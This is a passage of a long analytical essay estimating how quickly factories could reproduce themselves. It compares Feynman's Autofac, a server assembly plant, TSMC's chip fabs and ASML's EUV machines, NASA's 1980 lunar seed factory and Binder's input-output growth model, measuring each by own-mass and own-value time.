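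### Getting back to full size

Tiny machines make tiny goods, most of which have no use outside the shop. Feynman proposes that Autofacs build somewhat larger Autofacs, which then build still larger ones. Because replication takes longer at larger sizes, the quickest plan is to multiply at the smallest size and enlarge only at the end. In the comments, he compares one Autofac with one full-sized robot shop that starts on the same day. After a year there would be 1,000 Autofacs with a total weight of 50 tonnes, and four shops with a total weight of 25 tonnes. After two years the Autofacs would total 50,000 tonnes and the shops 100 tonnes.

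Feynman gives no figure for how long enlarging takes. If it takes half a year, the Autofacs lose five doublings, or a factor of 32. After one year they have produced the equivalent of 1.6 tonnes of full-sized machinery, compared with the shops' 25 tonnes. They draw level after about a year and a half, and after two years they are ahead by almost 1,600 tonnes to 100. The delay matters less the longer growth continues, so it does not rule out the plan if the five-week figure is right.

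### Steel, power and the starter pack

The Autofac shapes steel but does not make it. Feynman estimates, by scaling down from the US economy, that its inputs are 92 per cent steel by weight, 6 per cent lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2 per cent everything else. He would have the Autofacs build a steel mill, which must be large because a small pool of molten metal cools too fast. He roughly guesses that the smallest practical mill could supply 15,000 Autofacs. The mill would use hydrogen to turn iron ore into metal. Feynman had not worked out how much electricity this takes, but a typical estimate for the method is about 4 kWh per kilogram, or 240 kWh for one Autofac's steel.

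The machining needs much more energy. An Autofac draws 3 kW continuously, or about 2,600 kWh over five weeks, and Feynman wants the Autofacs to build wind turbines to supply it. A modern turbine contains roughly 120 kg of steel and iron per kilowatt of rated power and, on a windy site, averages perhaps 40 per cent of its rating. Each Autofac would need about 900 kg of turbine, 18 times its own weight. Turbines cost around $8 a kilogram, compared with $22 for machine tools. If price is a fair guide to the work required, making the turbine takes as long as making six or seven Autofacs, and the replication time rises from five weeks to nearly 40.

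Shrinking the shop makes this problem worse, because a shop that works five times faster needs five times as much power per kilogram. But the shop may need less than 3 kW. Cutting away the few kilograms of waste steel takes less than 1 kWh, so nearly all the electricity must go to the oven, pumps, electronics and motors. If a careful design used 0.5 kW, the replication time with power included would be about 11 weeks.

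Feynman calls the remaining 2 per cent the "starter pack". It is about a kilogram of copper wire, abrasives, insulation, electronics and other items that the Autofac cannot make. One commenter argued that weight understates its importance, and that sales value or the number of workers would better measure the effort needed to make it. Feynman agreed that these parts are far more valuable per kilogram than steel.

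Shrinking the shop also multiplies the electronics, because 125 Autofacs weigh as much as one full-sized shop and each needs its own cameras, motor controllers and radio. Feynman imagines a billion Autofacs on Baffin Island, in the Canadian Arctic, after three years. The last doubling alone would use half a billion starter packs in five weeks, or 100 million a week. For comparison, the world makes about 24 million smartphones a week. If outside factories supply the packs, the Autofacs can double every five weeks only as long as those factories keep up.

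### Is a simpler shop a slower one?

Several commenters thought that the design gave up too much efficiency. One pointed out that the whole industrial economy already copies itself, and that its engineers use plastics, carbide cutting tools and specialised machines because these are cheaper. Using only steel and a few general-purpose tools instead should make production worse. Another gave the example of a motor's core, which is a stack of thin steel plates. Factories stamp these plates out quickly, but milling them one by one would be very slow and produce a lot of scrap.

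Feynman aims for the shortest replication time and accepts that the Autofac would be inefficient. He argues that waste is acceptable as long as the output is worth more than the inputs. He thinks roughly six alloys would do instead of thousands, and that old-fashioned steel cutters could replace carbide, since the shop can soften, reshape and harden them again. His design includes a small rolling machine for thin plate, and the Autofacs could build a proper rolling mill later.

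This reply works for materials, which are cheap, but less well for machine time. Wasting half the steel adds little to the cost of a copy, but spending ten times as many hours on the only mill directly lengthens the replication time. Feynman says he has included every special machine that saves a great deal of labour, and admits that five weeks is too short if he has missed any. The motor plates suggest that he may have missed a stamping press.

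People who had worked with automated machining raised a different problem. One described cells of machine tools that could run for six hours or more without help but still needed people to do many small jobs and fix breakdowns. Another estimated that the design alone would take 100 to 1,000 years of work by top engineers. The design work happens only once, but requests for help grow with the number of machines. If a fixed number of people handle them, each Autofac must need help half as often every five weeks, and a thousand times less often after a year. Feynman's plan is to teach each solution to every Autofac, so that nobody has to solve a problem twice. He conceded that he could only hope new problems would become rare quickly enough.

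## Electronics plants: device assembly and chip fabs

The electronics in an Autofac's starter pack come from two kinds of plant. Assembly plants solder chips onto circuit boards and fit the boards into finished products, while chip fabs (fabrication plants) make the chips. Own-mass time is a misleading measure for both. It makes assembly plants look nearly as fast as car plants, and it makes fabs look almost unable to copy themselves.

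### A server assembly plant

A hypothetical plant builds 1,000 AI servers a week. Each server holds eight AI processors and weighs about 130 kg, so the plant ships about 130 tonnes a week. Server makers don't publish the weight of their plants, so the equipment figures here are rough guesses.

The work begins on the circuit board lines, where a printer spreads solder paste on a bare board, placement machines set tens of thousands of components an hour onto the paste, an oven melts it, and cameras check the joints. Workers then fit the boards, fans and power supplies into a case and run each server at full power for a day or two to find faults. The plant's equipment weighs 600 tonnes: five board lines at 20 tonnes each, 150 tonnes of benches and lifts, and 350 tonnes of test racks, transformers and cooling equipment. The plant ships 600 tonnes of servers in under five weeks. Including the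 building, which covers 30,000 square metres at a tonne per square metre, raises the own-mass time to four and a half years.

A phone plant would take much longer than a server plant to produce its own mass, but only because phones are light. A thousand servers weigh as much as 650,000 phones, and assembling the phones takes far more benches and workers.

Binder puts the price of an eight-processor server at $275,000, so the imaginary plant ships $275 million of goods a week. If the plant cost $150 million to build, its own-value time by shipments is four days, shorter than the two weeks for Tesla's Megafactory. But firms that assemble servers for other companies work on thin margins, and their value added may be only 5 per cent of shipments. Measured by value added, the own-value time is then 11 weeks.

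Most of a server's price comes from its chips. The eight processors contain about 12 grams of silicon, roughly a ten-thousandth of the server's weight.

### A chip fab by weight

A fab starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon usually 300 mm across. Its machines lay down a film, coat it with a light-sensitive material, print a pattern with light, etch away the unwanted parts, and then start on the next layer. A wafer of advanced chips goes through more than a thousand steps in about three months.

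A 300 mm wafer is 0.775 mm thick, so its volume is 55 cubic centimetres and it weighs 128 grams. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, shipped 15.0 million wafers in 2025, counting smaller ones as fractions of a 300 mm wafer (TSMC (2026) gives 12.9 million for 2024). The 2025 wafers weighed about 1,920 tonnes in total, as much as the cars Tesla's Shanghai plant ships in nine hours.

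The heaviest machines in an advanced fab are EUV lithography machines, which print the finest patterns using extreme ultraviolet light. One weighs about 180 tonnes. If it exposes 150 wafers an hour for 8,000 hours a year, and each wafer has 20 layers that need it, it handles 60,000 finished wafers a year. Those wafers weigh 7.7 tonnes, so the machine takes 23 years to process its own weight in wafers. The same wafers also need hundreds of other machines.

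The next table estimates the weight of a fab that makes a million advanced wafers a year. The floor area is about what TSMC planned for the first three phases of its Fab 18 in Tainan. Fab buildings are heavy because they have thick concrete floors to keep vibration away from the machines.

| Part of the fab | Basis of the estimate | Tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | 17 at 180 t | 3,000 |
| Other process and measuring machines | 3,000 at 8 t | 24,000 |
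| Pumps, pipes, air, water and power | Allowance | 30,000 |
| **All machinery** | | **57,000** |
| **Buildings** | 900,000 m² at 2 t | **1,800,000** |

A million wafers weigh 128 tonnes. The fab therefore takes about 450 years to produce the mass of its machinery, or about 14,500 years if the buildings count too. Even if the estimate is wrong by a factor of three, matching the mass of the machinery alone would take more than a century.

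Even that overstates how much mass the fab produces. TSMC buys its wafers as blank discs from other companies and adds layers only a few micrometres thick, so nearly all the weight of a finished wafer was already there when it arrived.

### The same fabs in dollars

In a second interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Shulman compared TSMC's plant with its sales. In 2022 the company had about $100 billion of plant and equipment and about $70 billion of revenue. At that rate, its sales equal the value of its plant and equipment in 1.4 years, which is its own-value time by shipments.

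As with robot factories, doubling in a year would mean paying for all the fabs out of one year's revenue. On these figures, TSMC's revenue would need to rise 2.4 times, from $70 billion to $170 billion. Shulman thought buyers could afford the increase. Nvidia's H100 processor cost around $30,000 and, in Shulman's view, has roughly the computing power of a human brain. Skilled workers on $100 an hour earn that much in 300 hours. Even if the whole price of the processor rose 2.4 times, a month of continuous work at that wage would cover it. The rise could be far smaller, because the silicon from TSMC probably accounts for only a few hundred dollars of the price. As with robots, though, the calculation uses human wages, which would fall as AI workers multiplied.

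The ratio has since improved. TSMC's revenue in 2025 was NT$3,809 billion ($122 billion), and its plant and equipment had a book value of NT$3,691 billion at year-end, so the own-value time was just under a year.

But book value is a poor guide to the cost of rebuilding the fabs. Accountants write off a machine over a fixed period, typically about five years for chip-making equipment, and many machines run for much longer. TSMC's machinery originally cost NT$6,237 billion, but its book value was NT$1,437 billion, less than a quarter of that. The depreciation charge implies that about half of the machinery, by cost, had been written down to zero. Yet TSMC disposed of only about 1 per cent of its machinery during the year.

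A problem in the opposite direction is that the book value includes NT$1,519 billion of unfinished equipment and buildings, which produced none of the year's wafers.

| TSMC's plant at the end of 2025 | NT$ billion | Years of 2025 revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Book value, finished plant only | 2,172 | 0.6 |
| Book value, all plant | 3,691 | 1.0 |
| Original cost, finished plant only | 7,566 | 2.0 |
| Original cost, all plant | 9,085 | 2.4 |

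The original cost of the finished plant is the best match for replacement cost, and it gives an own-value time by shipments of about two years. The match is imperfect because construction has become more expensive since TSMC built its older fabs, while a new machine often does the work of more than one old one.

TSMC's operating profit was 50.8 per cent of revenue in 2025, and depreciation was another 18 per cent. If pay came to about a tenth, value added was nearly four fifths of revenue, compared with a quarter at Tesla's Shanghai plant. That would make TSMC's own-value time, measured by value added, two and a half years.

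The accounts also allow a rough estimate of the construction lag. TSMC spent NT$1,161 billion on plant in 2025 and put NT$721 billion of plant into service, while plant under construction averaged about NT$1,300 billion. Dividing that average by the spending gives a lag of 1.1 years, and dividing it by the plant put into service gives 1.8 years. With a lag of a year and a half and an own-value time of two years, the formula for steady growth gives a doubling time of 2.2 years. This assumes that TSMC could spend all its revenue on new fabs and that suppliers could build them at today's prices. TSMC's wafer output actually rose by 16 per cent in 2025, a rate that would double it in about four and a half years.

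TSMC's sales have continued to climb in 2026. *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* (Nordqvist, 2026) gives its third-quarter revenue as NT$1,494 billion. A balance sheet from earlier in the year, on financialreports.eu, puts the book value of its plant at NT$3,955 billion. By those figures, the own-value time has dropped to eight months, though the book value has probably risen since that balance sheet and has all the faults just described.

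### What mass gets wrong

The table below compares the two electronics plants with Tesla's car plant. The chip fab's mass figures come from the estimate above, and its value figures are for TSMC as a whole.

| | Car plant | Server assembly | Chip fab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own-mass time, machinery only | 1.6 weeks | 5 weeks | 450 years |
| Own-mass time, with buildings | 34 weeks | 4.5 years | 14,500 years |
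| Own-value time, shipments | 9 weeks | 4 days | 2 years |
| Own-value time, value added | 38 weeks | 11 weeks | 2.5 years |

A chip fab is almost 15,000 times slower than a car plant when measured by the mass of machinery, but only between three and four times slower when measured by value added. The measures differ so much because own-mass time counts every kilogram equally, while a fab puts a lot of work into little material. TSMC's wafers sold for about $7,000 each, or $55,000 a kilogram, around 3,000 times the price of a car per kilogram.

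Measuring output by mass makes plants with heavy, cheap products look fast. Suppose a cement works weighs 150,000 tonnes and makes a million tonnes a year. It produces its own mass in eight weeks. But if it costs $200 million and sells its cement for $100 a tonne, it takes two years to produce its own value, about as long as TSMC takes.

This is a problem for any argument based on the average time factories take to make their own weight, because that average depends mostly on how much of the economy's output is heavy. An economy that switched from making chips to crushing gravel would seem to replicate faster, even though it could no longer make a robot's controller. Even cars and humanoid robots differed in price per kilogram by a factor of more than ten.

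### The limits of value

Value is a better guide than mass, but the value of output includes profit, as it did at the car plant. TSMC has few competitors, and half of its revenue is operating profit. If competition cut its operating margin to 10 per cent while its costs stayed the same, revenue would fall to about NT$2,080 billion. The own-value time would rise from 2.0 to 3.6 years, even though the machines and the wafers they make would be unchanged.

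Scarcity has a similar effect. When a shortage doubles the price of memory chips, the own-value time of every memory fab halves, but nobody can build a memory fab any faster. Scarcity may account for some of TSMC's recent improvement. Its revenue in US dollars grew by 36 per cent in 2025 on 16 per cent more wafers, so revenue per wafer rose by 17 per cent. Part of that rise reflects better chips, as the share of wafer revenue from its 3-nanometre process, then its most advanced in large-scale production, rose from 18 to 24 per cent.

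A more general objection is that today's prices come from an economy in which people do most of the work, and prices would shift greatly once machines did it. Binder gives the same warning about dollar figures for a fast-growing automated economy.

How much this matters depends on which prices change. Own-value time is one price divided by another, so it would not change if automation halved the cost of both fabs and wafers. If automation halved the cost of a fab, which includes a lot of skilled labour along the supply chain, but cut the price of a wafer by only 15 per cent, TSMC's own-value time would fall from 2.0 years to 1.2. If a surge in demand doubled the price of fabs, it would rise to 4 years. These estimates all lie between one and four years, while own-mass time is 450 years. Own-value time is therefore usable for a first estimate, as long as the difference between one year and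 two is not given much weight.

We also cannot tell from the value of a plant's output whether that output could be used to build more plants. TSMC buys its lithography machines, so if every chip maker tried to double its capacity in the same year, the number of machines for sale would limit growth.

### The lithography machine

Chips are the strongest evidence for the objection that precision components will hold back growth. A robot maker can use cheaper gears and accept a weaker arm, but nobody has found an easy substitute for the EUV machine.

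Inside the machine, a laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second. A first pulse flattens each droplet, and a second turns it into a plasma hot enough to give off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. The mirrors carry the light to a patterned plate, called a mask, and then shrink the pattern onto the wafer. They have to be smooth to within a fraction of a nanometre, which means that if one were as large as Germany, its biggest bump would be about a tenth of a millimetre high.

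Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines. Their mirrors, which take months to polish and measure, are made only by the German firm Zeiss, and another German firm, Trumpf, supplies the lasers. ASML delivered its first prototypes in 2006, but chip makers did not use EUV in volume production until about 2019. In the mid-2020s ASML shipped around 50 machines a year at a price of roughly $200 million each, and customers commonly waited a year or more.

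Even a company that can buy the machines may not be able to use them well. Samsung and Intel own EUV machines too, but both have had trouble matching TSMC's yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Much of the difference comes from thousands of small adjustments that TSMC's engineers have learned to make over years.

There is some evidence that this knowledge can be transferred to new sites. TSMC reports good yields at its first fab in Arizona and very good ones at its first in Japan, both of which began volume production at the end of 2024. But TSMC built and ran those fabs itself, with experienced staff from Taiwan, and the Arizona fab took more than three years to reach volume production after construction began. Fabs also record enormous amounts of data from every machine, so an AI would have more to learn from than in most factories. That data would help it run a new fab, but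 would not speed up the polishing of mirrors.

The shortage of EUV machines sets a fairly clear near-term limit on how fast chip output can grow. Chip makers have perhaps 300 in use. To double that number within a year, ASML would have to make six times as many as it did annually in the mid-2020s. If it increased production by 30 per cent every year, the number in use would double in a little over three years. Newer models process more wafers an hour, so chip output could grow somewhat faster than the number of machines.

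### How fast chip makers could expand

Shulman argues that past growth is a poor guide to how fast ASML and TSMC could grow, because they have never tried to expand at full speed. Like the gear makers, they fear being left with idle capacity, but that fear would fade in an AI boom with very high returns. He notes that companies making complex products have sometimes grown by 30 or 50 per cent a year for many years.

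TSMC's finances support this, since a lack of money did not hold the company back. In 2025 it had NT$2,768 billion in cash, enough for more than two further years of investment at that year's rate, and it declared dividends equal to about a third of its profit. Customers had also deposited NT$190 billion to reserve future capacity, so chipmaking already has some of the guarantees that gear makers lack.

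TSMC had also been too cautious about demand, as Shulman expected. By his account, the company said in 2023 that AI chips made up 6 per cent of its revenue and that their share would reach the teens within five years. By 2025, high-performance computing, a broader category that includes AI chips, made up 58 per cent of revenue.

Shulman's second obstacle is skilled staff, who take years to train and are painful to dismiss if demand falls. AI could remove this obstacle by guiding workers through headsets. Suppliers that now close at night could run around the clock, and designers could choose machines that are quick to build over ones that stay efficient for ten years. Shulman doesn't estimate how much time these changes would save, or discuss the mirrors separately in the interview.

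The events of 2026 are a fair test of how the industry responds when demand is no longer in doubt. ASML had planned to raise capacity by 30 per cent in 2027 and possibly by another 30 per cent in 2028 (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*). Growth at that rate would double capacity in a little over two and a half years, but ASML warned in October that its planned supply would not fully meet demand in 2027 or 2028 (Euronews, 2026, *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up*). Buyers were keen to secure orders as far ahead as 2030, and the company promised to expand further (Shilov, 2026, *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*).

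TSMC was more restrained. It kept its investment plan at up to $64 billion, about a third of its revenue at the third-quarter rate, and warned of economic pressures in 2027, according to Radar Digital's *TSMC has record profit of NT$ 763 billion in the 3rd quarter* (2026). Even in a boom, the two companies at the centre of the industry are expanding so slowly that doubling it would take years. Both caution and the time it takes to make equipment limit the pace, but their announcements do not show how much each contributes.

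### Are chips the bottleneck?

One commenter on Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* had long thought that doubling the production of cutting-edge chips might be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital, and that doubling it every year with current technology could be tricky. On balance, the commenter doubted that this would prevent a fairly fast industrial explosion, but wanted somebody to analyse it.

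Binder replied that chips are only a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, even on pessimistic assumptions about their cost, so the economy can make up for slow construction of chip plants by building more of them at once. As with gears, this applies only once the economy has the right mix of industries. The commenter answered that everything depends on whether a huge increase in spending can overcome long lead times in such a complex industry, and suggested that chips might become the bottleneck after the fourth doubling, if not the first. Binder acknowledged not having studied chips in detail, and that the data could hide a chip shortage inside a larger sector.

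Binder estimates that one eight-processor server can do the work of about 130 people. Matching the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers would therefore take 27 million servers, which contain 215 million processors. A wafer yields about 60 processors of this size, so making them would take 3.6 million wafers. TSMC made about 5 million advanced wafers in 2025, assuming they sell for an average of $15,000.

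Now suppose that the economy doubles every year and each doubling requires twice as many AI workers as the one before. The table compares the wafers this would take with TSMC's advanced output, assuming that output grows by 30 per cent a year and all goes to AI workers.

| Doubling | Total wafers needed so far (millions) | Total wafers made so far (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3.6 | 6.5 |
| Second | 11 | 15 |
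| Third | 25 | 26 |
| Fourth | 54 | 40 |

Chips run short at the fourth doubling, much as the commenter guessed. Growth in chip output of 44 per cent a year, a rate within the range Shulman cites, would be enough to complete that doubling. After that, chip output has to nearly double every year along with everything else, unless the chips or software improve.

Using older chip technology would delay the point at which the supply of EUV machines limits growth. Another reply in the thread pointed out that these machines may be hard to multiply quickly, but that chips with larger features would be much easier. TSMC made Nvidia's A100, the processor before the H100, without EUV. The A100 does about a third as many operations per second as the H100, so an economy relying on it would need around three times as many wafers and more electricity. But the older lithography machines used to make it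 are much simpler, and ASML sells several hundred of them a year. The Japanese companies Nikon and Canon also sell older types. If growth could continue despite the tenfold rise in costs that Binder tested, needing three times as many wafers would not stop it.

Memory could run short sooner. An H100 comes with 40 memory chips, which take up perhaps five times as much wafer area as the processor. The first doubling would therefore need about 18 million memory wafers, most of what the world makes in a year. Prices of ordinary computer memory were already rising steeply in late 2025, as AI data centres took a growing share of the supply and new fabs were still years from production.

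All of this depends on how much computing an AI worker needs. Binder uses an estimate for the human brain, for which the plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. If an AI worker needed 100 times as much computing as Binder assumes, the first doubling alone would take 360 million wafers, or 24 years of TSMC's entire output. Binder accepts that costs 1,000 times higher could slow growth greatly, but doubts they would stay that high for long, since the cost of running AI models has been falling fast.

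## Space factory designs that count growth in tonnes

A factory on the Moon has no local suppliers, so anything it can't make from the surrounding rock has to arrive by rocket. Its designers must therefore count the mines, smelters and power stations that are left out when calculating how long a car plant takes to produce its own mass. They usually measure growth in tonnes because the Moon has no market to set prices.

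*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) presents the best-known design, which a NASA team worked out in the summer of 1980. The team wanted to avoid trivial replication, in which somebody else has already done nearly all the work. For example, a robot might only have to put a fuse into another, otherwise finished robot. The team therefore required the lunar factory to start from soil.

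### NASA's lunar factory

The plan was to land a 100-tonne "seed", roughly the payload of four Apollo missions. Over a year it would unpack itself into a disc 120 metres across, under a roof of solar cells. Two robot loaders would dig soil from a pit around the edge. A chemical plant would dissolve the soil in hydrofluoric acid and separate out the metals and silicon. Casting machines and lasers would shape the parts, and robots would assemble them. The seed would use 4,000 tonnes of soil and 1.7 megawatts of power to make 100 tonnes of its own equipment in a year.

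The team chose that year and the 100 tonnes as targets, then estimated how much each part of the factory would have to weigh to keep that pace. The estimates totalled between 63 and 146 tonnes, whereas a total of 1,000 tonnes would have meant the target had failed.

| Part of the seed | Estimated mass (tonnes) | Weeks to make that mass at 100 tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|
| Paving robots, which melt soil into a floor | 12 | 6 |
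| Mining robots | 4.4 | 2 |
| Chemical plant | 15–76 | 8–40 |
| Parts making | 0.1–20 | 0.1–11 |
| Assembly, storage, transport and repair | 6–7 | 3–4 |
| Computers and navigation beacons | 3 | 2 |
| Solar roof | 22 | 11 |
| **Whole seed** | **63–146** | **33–76** |

The times in the last column can be added together, because every part of the factory has to support the same 100 tonnes of output. Making and assembling the parts would take 15 weeks at most, which fits Hanson's "few weeks to a few months". Power, chemistry, digging and floors bring the total to between eight and eighteen months. The time for a single machine can be even shorter. The 2.5-tonne acid-leaching unit in the chemical plant could produce 91 tonnes of material a year, or its own mass every ten days.

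These are working months. The team's growth table counts each working year as two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory would stop during the two-week lunar night. If each factory built one copy of itself per working year, there would be 512 factories after ten working years. If all the factories instead worked together on each new one, so that it could start work sooner, there would be about 12,000, and the total mass would double about every 17 calendar months.

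An earlier working group's estimate implies a somewhat shorter own-mass time of seven months. Freitas and Merkle report the group's estimate that 100 tonnes of lunar machinery that did not replicate would need 6,000 years to make a million tonnes of solar cells. That is 167 tonnes a year, though the output is solar cells and not more machinery. If the machinery could double every year for ten years before switching to solar cells, it would make the million tonnes in about six more years.

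### How rare elements slow the factory down

The chemical plant is the most uncertain large item in the table, and its size depends on how much soil the factory has to process. For each element, the team calculated an extraction ratio R, the kilograms of soil needed per kilogram of finished equipment:

R = O / (E × I)

O is the element's share of the equipment, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction that the chemistry recovers, which the team put at 0.93. The element with the highest ratio determines how much soil the factory must dig. Lunar soil is 13 per cent iron, so even a factory made entirely of iron would need only about 8 kg of soil for each kilogram of its own mass.

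Copper is much harder to get, because the soil contains only 14 parts per million of it. If copper made up 1 per cent of the equipment, R would be about 750, nearly 19 times the 40 that the team assumed. If the mining robots and chemical plant grew in proportion, the own-mass time would rise from about one working year to between four and sixteen. Importing a tonne of copper with each new factory would avoid both increases.

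The team avoided copper by using aluminium wire and got the whole design down to 18 elements. They estimated that a factory that needed all 84 elements in common industrial use would take 100 to 1,000 years to replicate.

Even with 18 elements, the factory has little hydrogen to spare. The 4,000 tonnes of soil contain about 200 kg of it, and the planned chemistry needs all 200 kg, with only 5 per cent allowed for losses. A bad leak could therefore stop a 100-tonne factory from copying itself. Researchers have since found ice near the lunar poles, and where the soil is 2.5 per cent water, about 70 tonnes of soil would hold that much hydrogen. But the ice lies in craters that sunlight never reaches, so the factory would have to bring in either the ice or the power.

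### A larger factory with people in it

A 2021 proposal for factories on the Moon, Mercury, Mars or asteroids gives up full automation and has astronauts guide the machines, or people on Earth in the case of the Moon. Many of these machines already exist on Earth and take very little time to produce their own mass. A 25-tonne pipe-making machine that runs 20 hours a day makes its own weight in thin steel pipe in two days. A nut-making machine takes 10 to 26 days. Since a piece of metal might pass through five machines and then a robot assembler, the proposal allows 12 to 20 days for shaping and assembly together. Haas's plant in California took about two weeks to make as many machine tools as it used, which suggests that this estimate is realistic.

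After ten to twelve doublings, the colony would have several million tonnes of equipment and structures, 20 to 50 gigawatts of power and tens of thousands of astronauts. That implies a starting mass of roughly 1,000 to 7,000 tonnes, at least ten times that of NASA's seed. The number of astronauts needed almost doubles each time the factory does, so growth would still depend on the supply of workers, a limit that Hanson's argument assumes machines will remove.

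Once it had grown to about a trillion tonnes, the colony would generate 5 to 10 watts per kilogram of its mass. This power supply affects the doubling time more than the speed of the pipe machines does, because the factory has to smelt metal before shaping it, and making aluminium takes about 80 megajoules (22 kWh) per kilogram.

### Energy per kilogram

In 2025 an online commenter proposed a shortcut that uses only energy. Suppose that a factory complex, including its power stations, uses p watts for every kilogram it weighs, and that making a kilogram of new equipment takes e joules, counted from the raw rock. A complex of mass M then makes pM/e kilograms a second, so its own-mass time is

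T = e / p

The commenter put e at about 100 megajoules (MJ) per kilogram and p at 1 to 10 watts per kilogram. The own-mass time is then 116 days at 10 watts per kilogram and 3.2 years at 1 watt per kilogram. The commenter summed this up as "several months to a year", which covers only the faster part of the range, since a factory needs at least 3.2 watts per kilogram to produce its own mass within a year.

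If new equipment started work at once, the doubling time would be 0.69 times the own-mass time, or between 80 days and 2.2 years. A three-month construction lag would raise the lower figure from 80 days to about 130 days. The commenter also assumed that nearly all output goes into growth and that machines almost never stand idle, whereas today's excavators are parked much of the time. If the same machines ran half the time, p would halve and the own-mass time would double.

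With 5 to 10 watts per kilogram of factory and 100 MJ needed per kilogram of product, the factory in the 2021 proposal would take four to eight months to produce its own mass. Shaping and assembly would take only 12 to 20 days, so the power supply would limit the rate of production.

When someone asked for sources for the two figures, the commenter named the 2021 proposal, a design for asteroids, and *Replicating systems concepts* (1982), the chapter on NASA's lunar factory. The NASA design doesn't match the figures very well. Its 1.7 megawatts come to 17 watts per kilogram of factory and about 540 MJ per kilogram of output, both outside the commenter's range. Dividing the energy by the power gives a year, but only because the team had fixed the year in advance. The team's lowest power estimate, 0.47 megawatts, is closer, at about 5 watts and 150 MJ per kilogram.

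The own-mass time depends on which figures are combined. NASA's power use and the commenter's energy requirement give ten weeks, while NASA's energy requirement and the commenter's lowest power use give 17 years.

All three sources describe designs for space, so none gives measurements from a working industry. The commenter had rarely seen estimates for a complete industrial system on Earth, and instead used the energy payback time of solar panels, which is about a year.

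The formula also goes wrong if e and p don't cover the same things. Feynman's Autofac would draw 60 watts per kilogram, but only about 3 if the mass of the wind turbine that powers it is included. The commenter gives the mass of everything people have built as 1.1 trillion tonnes, and humanity uses about 20 terawatts, or 0.02 watts per kilogram. With e at 100 MJ per kilogram, the formula gives more than 170 years for the world to produce its own mass. That is far too long, because most of the mass is concrete, gravel and brick, which take roughly a hundredth as much energy per kilogram as machinery. For a factory on Earth, e and p must therefore either both include the buildings or both exclude them.

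Used consistently, the energy method includes smelting, mining and power generation even when another company does them, whereas the own-mass times of single plants can leave them out. By this method, an own-mass time of a few weeks looks very hard to reach for a complete system with present equipment. At 100 MJ per kilogram, a time of four weeks would need about 41 watts per kilogram, averaged over everything from the excavators to the solar panels.

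### What still comes from Earth

NASA's team hoped that the lunar factory would eventually make everything, including its computers, but concluded that it might be more economical to make 90 to 95 per cent of the mass locally and bring the rest from Earth as "vitamin parts". In earlier designs for space factories that did not replicate, these parts made up 4 to 10 per cent of the mass and might include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. The 2021 proposal also calls for importing computers, robots and very complicated parts. Solar cells would probably come from Earth at first, because their active layers are less than a micrometre thick, but their glass covers would be made on the Moon.

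Such imports can be very light. By 1989 bare solar cells could produce 1,700 watts per kilogram, so one tonne of them, or 1 per cent of the mass of NASA's seed, would supply the 1.7 megawatts the seed needs in daylight.

Their share of the value is larger. A tonne of AI servers is about eight machines, which cost $2.1 million at the prices used earlier for a server plant. The other 99 tonnes of a lunar factory would cost about the same in total at the price of machine tools.

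The equipment that makes the imports may also be far heavier than the imports themselves. NASA's summary table lists 3 tonnes of equipment for making electronics but excludes it from the total, and an appendix lists 7 tonnes. A single EUV lithography machine weighs 180 tonnes, more than the whole seed. The comparison is a little unfair, since chips were much simpler in 1980 and a lunar factory might manage with old designs. The computers that plan its work could also stay on Earth and control it by radio, as the team suggested, though every robot would still need some electronics.

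Electronics make up so little of the mass that the commenter could reasonably ignore them in the energy estimate, but they can't be ignored when estimating growth. If a factory imports 5 per cent of its mass, each imported tonne lets it add 20 tonnes. If it imports 1 per cent, each tonne lets it add 100. Either way, the factory can keep doubling only if its imports double too, as with the Autofac's starter packs. With a fixed supply of 5 tonnes a year, NASA's factory could add only 100 tonnes a year.

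If 5 per cent of the mass comes from Earth, the first copy of the 100-tonne seed needs 5 tonnes of imports and the thirteenth doubling needs about 20,000 tonnes, more than all the world's rockets carried into space between 1990 and 2010.

Making the missing parts locally can require still more parts, because the machines that make them contain new parts of their own. According to Freitas and Gilbreath's book, the list of parts stays finite if each part requires fewer than one new part on average. With an average of 0.5, the list ends up twice as long as it began, and with 0.95, twenty times as long. Nobody on the book's team knew how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be.

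## All industries together: the input-output test

An economy can take most of a year to double even if it is full of plants that produce their own value within weeks, because the goods those plants make are only a small part of a new plant. Suppose machinery makes up 10 per cent of the value of new plant, and its makers have an own-value time of 4 weeks. The other 90 per cent is buildings, power lines, pipes and other goods, from industries with an own-value time of 60 weeks. Both times are based on value added, which excludes the work of a firm's suppliers.

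To produce $100 million of new plant a week, this economy needs $40 million of capital to make the machinery (4 weeks times $10 million) and $5,400 million to make everything else (60 weeks times $90 million). The total is $5,440 million, so the weighted average is 54.4 weeks. If all the output is new plant and starts operating immediately, the economy doubles in about 38 weeks.

Halving the machinery makers' time to 2 weeks shortens the doubling time by one day. Halving the other industries' time to 30 weeks cuts the doubling time to 19 weeks.

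### Binder's calculation

Real industries buy from one another and use different mixes of plant, so a simple average of two groups is not enough. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, did the full calculation for the United States with input-output tables, the government's accounts of what each industry buys from the others. The economist Wassily Leontief developed such tables in the 1930s and used them in 1945 to project how much steel the country would need in 1950. His projection was right to within a couple of percentage points.

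The newest detailed tables describe 2017. In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder divides the economy into 398 industries and collects three sets of numbers for each, all per dollar of yearly output:

- A, the steel, electricity and other goods the industry uses up
- B, the machines and buildings it has to own
- D, the machines and buildings that wear out each year

If x is the list of every industry's yearly output, that output has to cover all three needs:

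x = Ax + Dx + gBx

The last term is the new plant required by an economy growing at rate g. The equation omits households and exports because Binder wants the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. Only one mix of industries achieves this rate.

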